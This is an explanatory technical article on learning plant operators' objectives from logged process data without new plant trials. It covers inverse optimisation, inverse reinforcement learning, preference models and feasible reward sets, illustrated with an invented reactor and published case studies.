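# Learning what plant operators want from logged data, without new trials on the plant

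## What does it mean to learn what operators want from a plant log?

Refineries, chemical works and paper mills run largely on automatic control. Operators in the control room monitor the automatic controllers, change their setpoints (the values the controllers are meant to hold) and take over when automatic control is not enough. A plant log is the time-stamped record of sensor measurements, setpoints and operator actions. The plant's computers store it, often for years, in a database that engineers call a historian.

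Engineers would like to turn these logs into software that advises operators or makes some of their decisions. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, can find good decisions if it is given a numerical score for what happens. For a plant, that score often isn't written down. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*. Equipment wear is a real cost but hard to quantify, future demand is uncertain, nobody has settled how much throughput should count against flexibility, and sometimes the documentation is missing. An experienced person may still have a good feel for the right trade-offs. Learning what operators want means estimating the missing score from what they did and what they can tell us, without trying anything new on the plant.

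### What the log holds and what it lacks

The logs from a research batch distillation plant are a fair example of the data available for this kind of learning. According to *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), the plant's control system stored every sensor reading once a second. A separate event file listed the times of starts and stops, changes to the settings of actuators (devices such as valves and heaters that act on the process), breaches of safety thresholds, and moves to the next recipe step.

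The log also records alarms, which are easy to read too much into. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a chemical-process benchmark with 22 alarms, points out that an alarm does not by itself determine the right response. One equipment fault can set off several alarms. Acknowledging an alarm does not change the process, so a logged acknowledgement shows little more than that someone pressed a button.

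The manual moves in a plant log matter most for working out what operators want. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, note that operators typically handle recovery from alarms themselves because the possible causes vary so much. Process historians store these interventions, but hardly anyone analyses them.

A plant log usually doesn't record why an operator made a change. Suppose an operator cuts the feed at 3:10 a.m. The log shows the cut and the temperature before and after it, but not whether the operator feared overheating, wanted a quiet handover to the next shift or had just taken a call about a full storage tank. Some reasons are recorded elsewhere. At the plant in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), operators write incidents, investigations and corrections in an operating journal. The journal helps explain incidents, but it is less likely to explain the thousands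 of small adjustments made on an ordinary night. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes an industrial mixing plant where some of the process knowledge was in recipe documents and some was only in the operators' heads.

The log often also lacks any score of the result. Amazu and colleagues analysed logs of 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handling faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant, and had to build the scores themselves. For two of their three scenarios, they rated a performance as optimal if the recovery time was in the fastest quarter. They measured accuracy as the squared distance between a participant's setting and the middle of the range in the written procedure. These choices are reasonable, but they are the researchers' own, and an operator who had a good reason to settle near the edge of the permitted range would score badly on accuracy.

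Studies of reinforcement learning on process plants often have no record of what operators want, so the researchers write a score themselves. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, work with 100 start-ups of a simulated polymerisation reactor. Their score rewards closeness to the target concentration and temperature, and progress towards them. It doesn't penalise moving the controls, though real operators might well have done so, and the researchers had to assess that movement separately.

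### Why not simply try things?

Reinforcement learning software normally learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions according to their results. On a chemical plant, one badly chosen action can damage equipment, breach regulations or cause instability that spreads through the system, as Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*. They consider it infeasible to run a half-trained controller on a production plant, for economic as well as safety reasons. Even a safe mistake can cost money, because material that misses its specification goes to waste.

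Durkin and colleagues are also sceptical of experimenting on a simulator instead of the plant. Accurate dynamic simulators are expensive to build and maintain, so most processes don't have one, and those that exist tend to run slowly and miss some of the real plant's behaviour. The log, by contrast, already exists, and the trials it records took place under supervision.

### Three meanings of "what operators want"

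People use "what operators want" to mean at least three things: the goals behind the operators' actions, the judgements operators state when asked, and the firm's economic objective, which operators may not share.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that choices are an imperfect guide because people have limited time and knowledge, and that reports are less reliable when people answer dishonestly or the wording of a question sways them.

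The firm's objective looks easiest to write down. *ARRTOC* (2023), a work on real-time optimisation, scores one process by its profit, which is product revenue minus the costs of feed, energy and liquid held in a tank, with the steam temperature kept between 400 and 450 K. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) gives a broader version, in which the engineer must guarantee quality, obey the safety rules and maximise profit over the plant's whole life. This version is harder to write down because lifetime profit depends on wear and reliability, costs that Dixit and colleagues describe as hard to quantify.

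Dixit and colleagues also show how much the three can differ in practice. They studied production planners at the chemical company Dow, not control-room operators, so the parallel is imperfect. From 70 past plans, they inferred how much weight the planners gave to each of seven possible costs. The weight on the cost of holding inventory was zero, although this was the only cost in the problem with a known price. A planner confirmed in an interview that nobody calculates it; they keep stocks within target ranges instead. This need not conflict with what the firm wants, because the ranges may be a sensible substitute for the cost. The weights also implied more concern with stock at the end of a production run than at its start, but the planner said that, if anything, the opposite was true. They implied that planners carefully balance idle time against stock levels, but the planner said that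 idling the plant was hardly ever an option. A few of the plans did contain idle gaps, and the researchers did not know why.

People in control rooms often suspect that operators want more safety margin than the firm would choose. Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC*, a trade-press article on automatic controllers that use a model of the process to plan ahead, mentions an operator "safety cushion" that varies with experience and keeps the process away from its real limits. One remark in a trade magazine is weak evidence, and some of that cushion may be justified, but software that learns from such operators would learn the cushion too.

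Evidence on how well stated wishes match choices comes mostly from outside industry. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in an AI system's answers with how they rated 29,347 of those answers. Participants favoured answers from systems that others perceived as strong on the qualities the participants had named, but their stated priorities were a poor guide to which measurable features of the text they rewarded. In the experiments of *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI system better through choices than through written instructions, and often failed to recognise which method served them better. Operators know their equipment far better than most people know their taste in chatbot answers, so the gap between stated wishes and choices may be smaller in a control room,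 but it is unlikely to vanish.

When an operator says which of two recorded stretches went better, the answer has the form of a choice, but it belongs with the stated judgements because the operator doesn't have to live with the result. The people who run the plant have to decide which of the three meanings it should act on, since data can't settle that question.

### An invented reactor, and the vocabulary

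An invented reactor can illustrate the basic terms. It has two modes. At low feed it produces 10 tonnes an hour at 170 °C, and at high feed it produces 12 tonnes an hour at 185 °C. The operators' true reward for each hour is the output in tonnes, minus a penalty of 5 if the temperature exceeds 180 °C. The penalty stands for everything they dislike about running hot. Low feed is therefore worth 10 an hour and high feed 12 − 5 = 7. A firm that counted only tonnes would rank high feed above low feed. The log covers 1,000 hours, 10 of them at high feed. It records feed, temperature and output, but not the penalty.

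A *state* is a description of the plant at one moment. The example uses only the temperature, though a real plant needs many more variables. An *action* is what the operator does in that state, here choosing low or high feed for the next hour. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, and it may involve chance. The *behaviour policy* is the one the operators themselves follow, which is normally unwritten. In the example, operators following it choose high feed in 1% of hours.

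A *reward function* gives a number for each state and action, standing for what the operators want in that hour, and a *reward model* is an estimate of it. The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory: 240 for a day at low feed and 168 for a day at high feed. For processes that run on indefinitely, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, accordingly define the value of a policy π as

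$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

the average discounted return when π chooses the actions and r_t is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, staying at low feed forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and staying at high feed 70.

*Offline reinforcement learning* looks for a policy with a high value from a fixed set of recorded trajectories alone. The standard form assumes that the reward at every step is given. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) drop that assumption in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their data contain only states and actions, possibly from many different policies, and a person supplies a small number of comparisons. This setting is much closer to that of a plant with a historian and a few willing operators.

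Any policy worth learning will sometimes act differently from the operators. *Distribution shift* is the resulting difference between the states and actions in the log and those that the learned policy would produce. Durkin and colleagues explain that this is harmful because the algorithm has to estimate the value of actions that are not in the log, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If it badly overestimates an action's value, it will probably pick that action.

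*Coverage* describes how well the log contains the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Jiang and Xie measure it by dividing the share of time the policy spends on each state and action by their share of the log, then taking the largest value across all states and actions. The ratio is 1 / 0.01 = 100 for a policy that always runs the reactor at high feed, which makes up 1% of the log, and about 1.01 for one that always runs it at low feed. In *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it unrealistic to assume that a log contains all possible scenarios.

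One way to handle this is *pessimism*, which means scoring a policy by a low estimate of its value wherever the data leave that value uncertain. A simple version takes the best estimate and subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty. If measurements of hourly reward scatter equally in both modes, the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hours, so high feed, with 10 hours of data against 990 for low feed, has about ten times as much subtracted. On a simulated reactor, Chan and colleagues found that 13 of 15 start-ups failed with no subtraction, and none failed when they subtracted three standard deviations. However, automatic controllers had generated their log and the reward was known, so the result is about pessimism and not about learning what anyone wants.

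### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model needs some link between numbers and human answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of trajectories A and B, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in total reward. Equal totals give 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as A's total rises above the other. One hour of low feed has a total reward 3 higher than one hour of high feed, so the model predicts that operators prefer low feed about 95% of the time. To learn a reward, one adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this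 with one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots. It compares the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

The formula uses only the difference in reward, so adding 100 to every hour's reward would not change any prediction for segments of equal length. These comparisons can therefore show that low feed beats high feed by 3, but not that the two are worth 10 and 7. The 3 also depends on an assumption about how consistent people are. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows for this by multiplying the difference by a scale factor. With a factor of 0.5, the 95% falls to 82%.

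Taken literally, the model also predicts too much agreement on long segments. Over three hours the difference grows to 9 and the predicted agreement exceeds 99.9%, but a tired operator at the end of a shift won't be that consistent. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%. A deeper problem is that people look at more than the total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports experiments in which a segment's start and end states influenced people's answers independently of the reward in between. An operator would probably mark down a stretch that ends with the reactor heating up, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the model a useful approximation, which seems about right.

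Comparisons are one of four sources of information about the reward that require no trial on the plant. The four sources differ considerably in what operators must do and what data is needed.

| Source | What the operator has to do | What the data have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | Nothing new | States and actions from moments when the operator had a real choice |
| Comparisons of logged segments | Look at two recorded stretches and pick the better one | Segments that differ in ways the operator cares about, including some that went badly |
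| What-if questions | Judge what another action would have led to at a logged moment | Enough context around that moment to support a judgement |
| Simulated behaviour | Judge behaviour that never took place on the plant | Enough to build or check a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action |

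## How can an objective be inferred from recorded actions alone?

To infer an objective from recorded actions, analysts usually assume that the operators were doing nearly as well as they could by that objective. The analysts list things the operators might care about, such as output, stock levels or hours spent too hot. They then search for the weights on those items that make the recorded decisions look best, or nearly best, among the options available at the time.

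Two research fields infer objectives from recorded actions. *Inverse optimisation* starts from a planning problem with known constraints and an unknown objective, and treats each recorded decision as a solution to it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* treats a sequence of actions as the product of a policy that collects reward step by step. A simpler alternative, behaviour cloning, trains software to copy the actions without inferring an objective. Dixit and colleagues prefer to recover the objective because people can read it and it tends to carry over better to situations outside the records.

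Suppose an analyst studying the invented reactor guesses that operators value each tonne at 1 and dislike temperatures above 180 °C, but doesn't know the size of the penalty, p. An hour at low feed is then worth 10, and an hour at high feed 12 − p. The operators ran at low feed in 990 of 1,000 hours, which makes sense if p is any value from 2 upwards, including the true value of 5, but not if it is smaller. The 10 hours at high feed make sense only if p is at most 2. Real records contain many such conflicts, so the analyst needs a measure of how badly a set of weights fits the record as a whole.

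### The suboptimality loss and how to minimise it

Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, set out the measure that the Dow study also uses. It works with costs, which are simply negative rewards. Let x_i be the i-th recorded decision, u_i the circumstances in which somebody made it (orders and current stocks, say), and S_i the set of all decisions that were feasible in those circumstances. The vector c(u_i; θ) gives the cost of each part of a decision, and depends on the unknown weights θ. The *suboptimality loss* is

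$$\Delta_i(\theta) = c(u_i;\theta)^{\top} x_i - \min_{\tilde{x} \in S_i} c(u_i;\theta)^{\top} \tilde{x}.$$

This is how much the recorded decision's objective value would exceed the feasible minimum if θ were the true weights. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the recorded decision is optimal for θ.

The suboptimality loss is easier to compute than a more obvious measure, the distance between the recorded decision and the one that the weights predict. Using that distance requires every predicted decision to be an optimal solution of its own planning problem during the search for weights, and the computation soon becomes too heavy as records accumulate. However, the suboptimality loss is less accurate. In a synthetic staffing problem, Holani and colleagues found weights with an average loss of only 0.11%, but the schedules those weights predicted differed from the recorded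 ones by 5.54%. This can happen because a recorded decision can be nearly optimal under the weights without closely resembling the predicted one.

Dixit and colleagues look for the cost vector ĉ that solves

$$\min_{\hat{c},\,\epsilon \ge 0} \; \sum_i \epsilon_i + \lambda \lVert \hat{c} \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{c}^{\top} x_i - \hat{c}^{\top} \tilde{x} \le \epsilon_i \;\; \text{for every } i \text{ and every } \tilde{x} \in S_i.$$

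Each ε_i ends up equal to the suboptimality loss of decision i. The term with λ favours objectives with few non-zero weights. A constraint rules out setting all the weights to zero, since every decision would then be equally good.

The difficulty is that there may be infinitely many feasible alternatives x̃, each with its own constraint. A cutting-plane algorithm gets round this by adding only the alternatives that matter:

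1. The *master problem* finds the weights with the smallest total loss, using only a short list of alternatives for each recorded decision. It is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.
2. The *cut-generating problems*, one per recorded decision, take those weights as true and find the best decision that was feasible in the circumstances.
3. If that decision beats the recorded one by more than ε_i, the algorithm adds it to the list and returns to step 1. The new constraint is called a cut because it removes some sets of weights from consideration.
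4. The algorithm stops when no cut-generating problem turns up a better alternative than the current losses allow.

Holani and colleagues point out that the loop must end, because a best decision always lies at a corner of the feasible region and a bounded region of this kind has finitely many corners. The computation uses only the records and the written constraints, so it requires no trials on the plant.

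On the invented reactor, the loop infers p = 2, a value at which the operators would be indifferent between the two modes, although they chose low feed 99% of the time. If p starts at 0, the cut-generating problems return high feed, which beats the recorded choice by 2 in each of 990 hours, so the master problem raises p. Once p is above 2, low feed becomes the better choice and the 10 hours at high feed count as mistakes. The total loss is 990 × (2 − p) below 2 and 10 × (p − 2) above it, so the best fit is p = 2, where the loss is zero. Real decisions are made in more varied circumstances, which helps, but minimizing this loss always has some tendency to flatten the objective when decisions conflict.

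Holani and colleagues found that leaving rules out of the model can badly distort the inferred objective. They invented a planner who allocates 15 products to three facilities, maximising total return while making no more than five products at any one facility. When the model included candidate rules about the number of products, the method found the five-product rule and gave total return a weight of 48.8, against 1 for each of two irrelevant terms. When the model had no such rules, all three weights came out at exactly 1. An analyst who saw only those weights might conclude that the planner cared equally about all three terms, when the planner cared only about total return and was following a rule the model could not express.

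### What the Dow planners' weights revealed

The Dow study applied this method to a plant that makes eight products on a single production unit, in a fixed, repeating order. Planners decide how long each campaign, or run of batches of one product, should last. Several planners wrote the 70 past plans, which each covered 200 time periods, and the researchers treated these planners as one decision-maker. They fitted the weights on 50 plans and tested them on the other 20, repeating this for five random splits.

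The seven candidate cost terms came from an interview with a planner: the cost of holding inventory, four penalties for stock outside its target range (too low or too high, at the start or end of a campaign), a penalty for production cycles of the wrong length, and a penalty for gaps in production. The researchers left out some business-specific objectives for confidentiality, which is a little worrying given how a missing rule affected the synthetic planner.

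Dixit and colleagues compared three models. One that counted only inventory cost predicted much lower stocks than the planners chose. Adding the four stock penalties made the predictions more realistic, and the full seven-term model was the most accurate. That model produced the zero weight on inventory cost, and its penalties for too little stock were far larger than those for too much. Cycle length and production gaps also had fairly large weights.

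The researchers turned these results into hypotheses about how planners think and asked an expert planner to judge them. The first six hypotheses come from the seven-term model, and the seventh comes from its errors, which grew towards the end of each plan. The next three come from a version in which the weights could differ between four successive blocks of 50 periods, and the last comes from a version in which they could also differ by product.

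| Hypothesis | Verdict | The expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planners don't directly consider inventory cost | True | They keep stocks within target ranges instead |
| 2. Avoiding too little stock matters more than avoiding too much | True | Missing a sale is worse than storing extra product |
| 3. Stock at the end of a campaign gets more attention than stock at the start | False | If anything the opposite, since later revisions can still change the end |
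| 4. Consistent cycle lengths are important | True | They balance inventory cost against uncertain demand |
| 5. Planners strongly want to reduce downtime | True | They run continuously except for planned maintenance |
| 6. Planners carefully balance production gaps against stock levels | False | Idling the plant is so rarely worthwhile that they seldom consider it |
| 7. Planners care more about the early part of a plan | True | Demand in the later part is only a forecast and will change |
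| 8. They try harder to avoid low stock early in a plan | True | An early shortage also delays later orders |
| 9. Cycle length matters more late in a plan | True | Early on, they stretch or shorten cycles to fill actual orders |
| 10. Stock at the start of a campaign gets more attention than stock at the end | True | The same reason as for rejecting hypothesis 3 |
| 11. Planners focus on some products more than others | True | Profit margins and customers' priorities differ |

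The mistake in hypothesis 3 probably arose because the model used one set of weights for the whole plan. Once the weights could change over time, the penalty for low stock at the start of a campaign became larger than the penalty for low stock at the end, especially in the early periods. The simpler model had predicted unseen plans reasonably well even though it ranked two of the planners' concerns in the wrong order, so good predictions are not enough to show that the weights are right.

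Hypothesis 6 probably failed for the same reason that the reactor's penalty came out too low. A very large penalty on gaps would have given the few plans with idle gaps very poor scores, so the fitted weight had to stay moderate. The method cannot detect that a gap had an outside cause, so it treats the exception as part of the trade-off.

Nine out of eleven is a good score, but it somewhat overstates the method's success. A planner had supplied the list of terms, so an expert was unlikely to deny that cycle length or downtime mattered. The harder test is whether the relative sizes of the weights are right, and both mistakes concerned those sizes. Hypothesis 11 also provides weaker support than it appears to, because the expert agreed only that some products matter more. The researchers never learned whether the weights had identified the right ones. They note that a large penalty for low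 stock of one product could just mean that its demand forecasts were usually too low.

The parallel with control-room operators is even weaker because the planners revised their plans regularly, so only the first few periods of each plan took effect. This helps inference in one way, since a plan shows what the planners intended before any disturbance interfered. But the expert confirmed that planners don't try very hard to optimise the later periods, which undermines the assumption that the whole plan was nearly optimal.

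Dixit and colleagues attribute their success with only 50 training plans to writing out all the constraints, which left only the weights to learn. To do the same for control-room actions, an analyst would need an equally good account of how the plant responds to them.

### From single plans to sequences of actions

An operator who cuts the feed at 3:10 may still be dealing with the consequences at 5:00. Judging whether another action would have been better requires knowing how the plant would have responded to it, which makes inverse reinforcement learning harder to do from a log.

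The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most algorithms in the field as a loop of two linked steps. The algorithm adjusts the weights in the reward function, works out a good policy for the new reward, compares that policy with the recorded behaviour and repeats. Much of the process-control work uses a version called *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that people choose better trajectories more often without always choosing the best, so that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. If υ(τ) lists the totals of each reward term along trajectory τ (tonnes produced, hours above 180 °C and so on) and w is the list of weights, then

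$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\,w \cdot \upsilon(\tau)}.$$

To make the log as probable as possible under this model, the algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the average total of its term in the log minus the average total under the current policy. If the current policy spends more hours above 180 °C than the operators did, the algorithm increases the penalty for those hours. It stops when the averages match.

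For the reactor, this model predicts about 47 hours at high feed out of 1,000 if the penalty is 5. The log has only 10, so fitting raises the penalty to about 6.6, where the prediction matches the log. This estimate is closer to the true penalty than the 2 from the suboptimality loss, but it is still too high because the invented operators are more consistent than the model assumes.

The difficulty is finding out what would happen "under the current policy", which usually means running that policy. This takes one line of arithmetic in the reactor example, but for a real unit it takes a simulator, a model of the process or the plant itself.

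### Mowbray's reactor, and what "offline" means there

Mowbray, Smith and colleagues (2021) proposed a two-step method in *Using process data to generate an optimal control policy*. The first step, which they call offline, infers a reward function and a matching policy from past process data. The second uses reinforcement learning to improve that policy online, on the running process. This second step involves new trials on the plant, so only the first could meet the condition of avoiding them.

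Even the first step needs a process model as well as a log. After each change to the weights, the algorithm trains a new policy by running it repeatedly on the model, then runs it again to measure the averages. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that they use "offline" differently from machine-learning researchers. Their offline step happens away from the plant, but it relies on a process model good enough to train the policy on.

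The method was tested on a simulated stirred-tank reactor whose concentration and temperature had to be controlled. The demonstrations came from PID controllers rather than human operators. PID controllers are the standard feedback controllers in industry, and they respond to the current error, its accumulated history and its rate of change. For each controlled quantity, the reward had three terms: closeness to the setpoint, accumulated error and how fast the error was changing.

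With a well-tuned controller and 500 simulated runs, the method needed only four rounds. The learned policy averaged scores of 21.41 for closeness to the concentration setpoint and 20.76 for closeness to the temperature setpoint, while the controller averaged 21.63 and 20.68.

In a second, more informative test, Mowbray and colleagues replaced the controller with a sluggish one that often failed to reach the new setpoints within the run. The learned policy matched this controller less closely, and the weights on closeness to the setpoints were negative, at −0.259 for concentration and −0.182 for temperature. Taken literally, these weights mean that the controller was trying to stay away from its setpoints. The researchers explain that the method assumes the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so it has to find a reward that favors falling short. Logs from a plant whose operators have long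 put up with a sticking valve could easily produce a similar result.

The online step then repaired the poor policy in about 24 minutes of further learning, but it used a different reward, one that Mowbray and colleagues wrote themselves to score closeness to the setpoints. The inferred reward was used only to produce the starting policy, so the improved controller is no evidence that the inferred reward was right. Writing a reward by hand is sensible when everyone agrees on the setpoints, but this repair isn't possible where nobody can write down the true objective.

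### Plants that run in several modes

A plant's log usually mixes different ways of running the plant, as the product, feedstock or target changes. If operators heat the reactor for one product and cool it for another, a single reward fitted to both sets of actions may not describe what they want for either product.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by representing the operating mode as a *latent variable*, a quantity that isn't in the log and has to be inferred. One neural network infers the mode from a trajectory. A second, the policy, chooses actions based on the state and the inferred mode. A third contains the reward function and is trained to distinguish recorded actions from the policy's, while the policy is trained to make its actions harder to distinguish. An extra term in the training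 objective rewards a strong link between the inferred mode and the resulting trajectory, since the other networks could otherwise learn to ignore the mode.

The first test used a simulated batch bioreactor with two modes that differ in one reaction parameter. The reward to recover was the product concentration at the end of the batch, minus a small penalty for moving the controls. The "experts" were programs already trained on that reward by reinforcement learning, and they supplied 2,112 trajectories. Lin and colleagues report that their method recovered both the policy and the reward, with values slightly below the experts'.

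In the second test, a simulated stirred-tank reactor had to move from 88 °C to either 90 °C or 86 °C. The researchers used trajectories from trained software and, separately, from a conventional feedback controller, with random variation in the incoming concentration. The learned controllers followed both setpoints acceptably, but those that learned from the trained software had a small lasting error. The modes were perhaps easier to identify than intended. The researchers treat the setpoint as unknown to the software, but its inputs included both the temperature and the distance from the setpoint, which add up to the setpoint. The feedback controller follows a fixed formula and has no reward function of its own, so copying it successfully is evidence of good imitation but little evidence that the method can infer what someone wants.

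Lin and colleagues' algorithm collects new trajectories from the current policy in every round, although they describe the training as purely offline. In these tests the trajectories came from simulated processes, but on a plant without a good simulator they would have to come from the plant itself. *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) rules out the adversarial method on which Lin's work builds because that method has to carry out the candidate policies.

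### Learning the reward from the log alone

Some methods need no simulator or live runs. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) presents one that never runs a candidate policy. Instead, it estimates the value of each action from the fixed data, with deliberately low estimates for actions that the data don't contain.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) discusses a related approach that uses a learned dynamics model. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the squared error in the recovered reward has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving this part takes four times as much data. The other depends on how wrong the learned model is. The guarantee doesn't extend directly to neural networks, which most people would want to use.

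Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, infer rewards without a model of the environment. They first fit a policy to the recorded actions. Then they look for reward weights under which no small change to that policy would improve its return, using the log to estimate the effect of small changes. This avoids finding the best policy for every candidate reward.

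*Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2020) applies inverse reinforcement learning to the historical control of Lake Como in Italy, where a human operator decides how much water to release through a dam. The aim was to infer the operator's preferences from a fixed set of records, without experiments. The method also had to allow for changes in the operator's behaviour over the years, which one would expect in a plant log that covers several managers and a few equipment upgrades. This case is much closer to a plant control room than a simulated controller is, though a dam is not a chemical plant.

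### Estimating what other actions would have led to

Bica and colleagues also learn from fixed records alone, and their method produces rewards that are unusually easy to read. They developed it for medicine, where trying out treatments to see what happens is often as unacceptable as experimenting on a plant. They express the reward for an action as a weighted sum of its expected results:

$$R(h_t, a_t) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{t+1}[a_t] \mid h_t\,\right].$$

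Here h_t is the history up to time t, including earlier actions, and Y_{t+1}[a_t] is the measurements that would follow at the next step if the doctor took action a_t. For a cancer patient, these might be the tumour's size and the severity of side effects. Both weights would normally be negative, since less of either is better, and a doctor who treats aggressively puts the larger weight on tumour size. In a plant, the measurements might be the next hour's output, temperature and energy use, and the weights would show how much of one the operators give up for another.

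The first stage of the method is to estimate these what-if results from the records, for actions that people took and for ones they didn't. Simply fitting a predictor to the data can go badly wrong. Operators tend to cut the feed when a reactor is already heating up, so a log may well contain many hot hours just after feed cuts, and a careless analysis would conclude that cutting the feed causes overheating. Bica and colleagues use a network designed to correct for this kind of bias. (People can supply what-if estimates too, but here they come entirely from the data.)

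The second stage finds the weights. It starts with random weights, works out a good policy for them, and estimates the total results that policy would accumulate. It then shifts the weights to bring those totals closer to the doctors'. It uses the what-if estimates, instead of a simulator, to fill in the next step after each action. The what-if estimator therefore does much of what a dynamics model would do, even though Bica and colleagues call the method model-free. Errors in the estimates will carry through to the weights.

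The first test of the method used simulated patients, where the true weights were −0.3 for tumour size and −0.7 for side effects. Given 10,000 trajectories, the method recovered these preferences better than the alternatives did over 10 runs. The learned policy agreed with the simulated doctor on 81.8% of actions. A version that used only current measurements and lacked the bias correction agreed on 62.5% and failed to recover the weights. History is likely to matter in a control room as well, since a temperature of 178 °C may call for a different action when it is falling than when it has been climbing for an hour.

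The researchers then applied the method to the records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. It gave the most weight to body temperature and the next most to white blood cell count, which is plausible because both are recognised signs of infection. The learned policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for the other methods. However, nobody knows the doctors' true weights, and agreement with medical guidelines is a fairly weak test. The method also assumes that the weights stay the same over time, but the Dow planners' weights changed.

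Two assumptions used to infer an objective from recorded actions alone look hard to satisfy in a plant. The first is that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and its results. This fails if, for example, an operator cuts the feed after a phone call about a full storage tank, and the tank's level also affects the process but isn't in the data. The second is that every action had some chance of being taken in every situation, but operating procedures exist largely to rule out certain actions in certain situations. If nobody has ever raised the feed temperature above 180 °C, the log contains no examples of what happens next, so any estimate of it has to come from the model's assumptions.

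## Why do the same actions fit several objectives?

If the operators of the invented reactor are choosing well, their steady use of low feed fits any penalty p of 2 or more for running hot. Penalties of 3 and 300, for example, lead to the same actions.

The difference in penalty is harmless until the plant changes. Suppose a new catalyst raises high-feed output to 14 tonnes an hour, still at 185 °C. High feed is now worth 14 − p, so it beats low feed if p is below 4. The old log fits both a penalty of 3, under which the plant should switch to high feed, and the true penalty of 5, under which it should stay at low feed.

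Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning did give a single estimate, about 6.6, but only by assuming how consistent the operators are. Let β measure their consistency, with β = 1 in the earlier calculation. The fit then requires

$$\beta\,(p - 2) = \ln\frac{990}{10} \approx 4.6.$$

If the operators are three times as consistent, p is about 3.5 instead of 6.6, and the software would recommend high feed with the new catalyst. The log can't show which β is right, because only the product affects the predictions.

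### The feasible reward set

In general, recorded actions determine a set of possible rewards, which researchers call the *feasible reward set*. This set is large even when the analyst knows the operators' policy perfectly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a result for people who follow the maximum-entropy model. Let π(a|s) be the probability that they take action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) the probability that state s′ follows. Pick any function v that gives a number to each state. The reward

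$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

then makes the observed policy optimal, where λ sets how much randomness the model expects. The analyst therefore has one free number for every state of the plant. The reason is that raising the reward now and lowering it later by a matching amount doesn't change which actions are best.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define the set for fixed records. If π_E is the operators' policy and J(π; r) is the value of policy π under reward r, the feasible set is

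$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : J(\pi_E; r) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi; r) \,\}.$$

A reward belongs to the set if no other policy would earn more of it than the operators' policy. An older definition required the operators' actions to be the best in every state, including states they never reach, but no one could establish that from a log.

Even under the newer definition, checking a reward requires knowing what other actions would have led to, and a log covers only some of them. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets, one contained in the true set of feasible rewards and one containing it. The *sub-feasible set* contains rewards that make the operators' policy optimal under every model of the plant that agrees with the log. The *super-feasible set* contains rewards that do so under at least one such model. If the log covers every state and action, both sets equal the true one. With less coverage,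 they can differ from each other. An engineer could check a proposed score for the plant with their algorithm, PIRLO, which sorts candidate rewards into those that are almost certainly feasible, those that almost certainly aren't, and those that can't be classified from the data.

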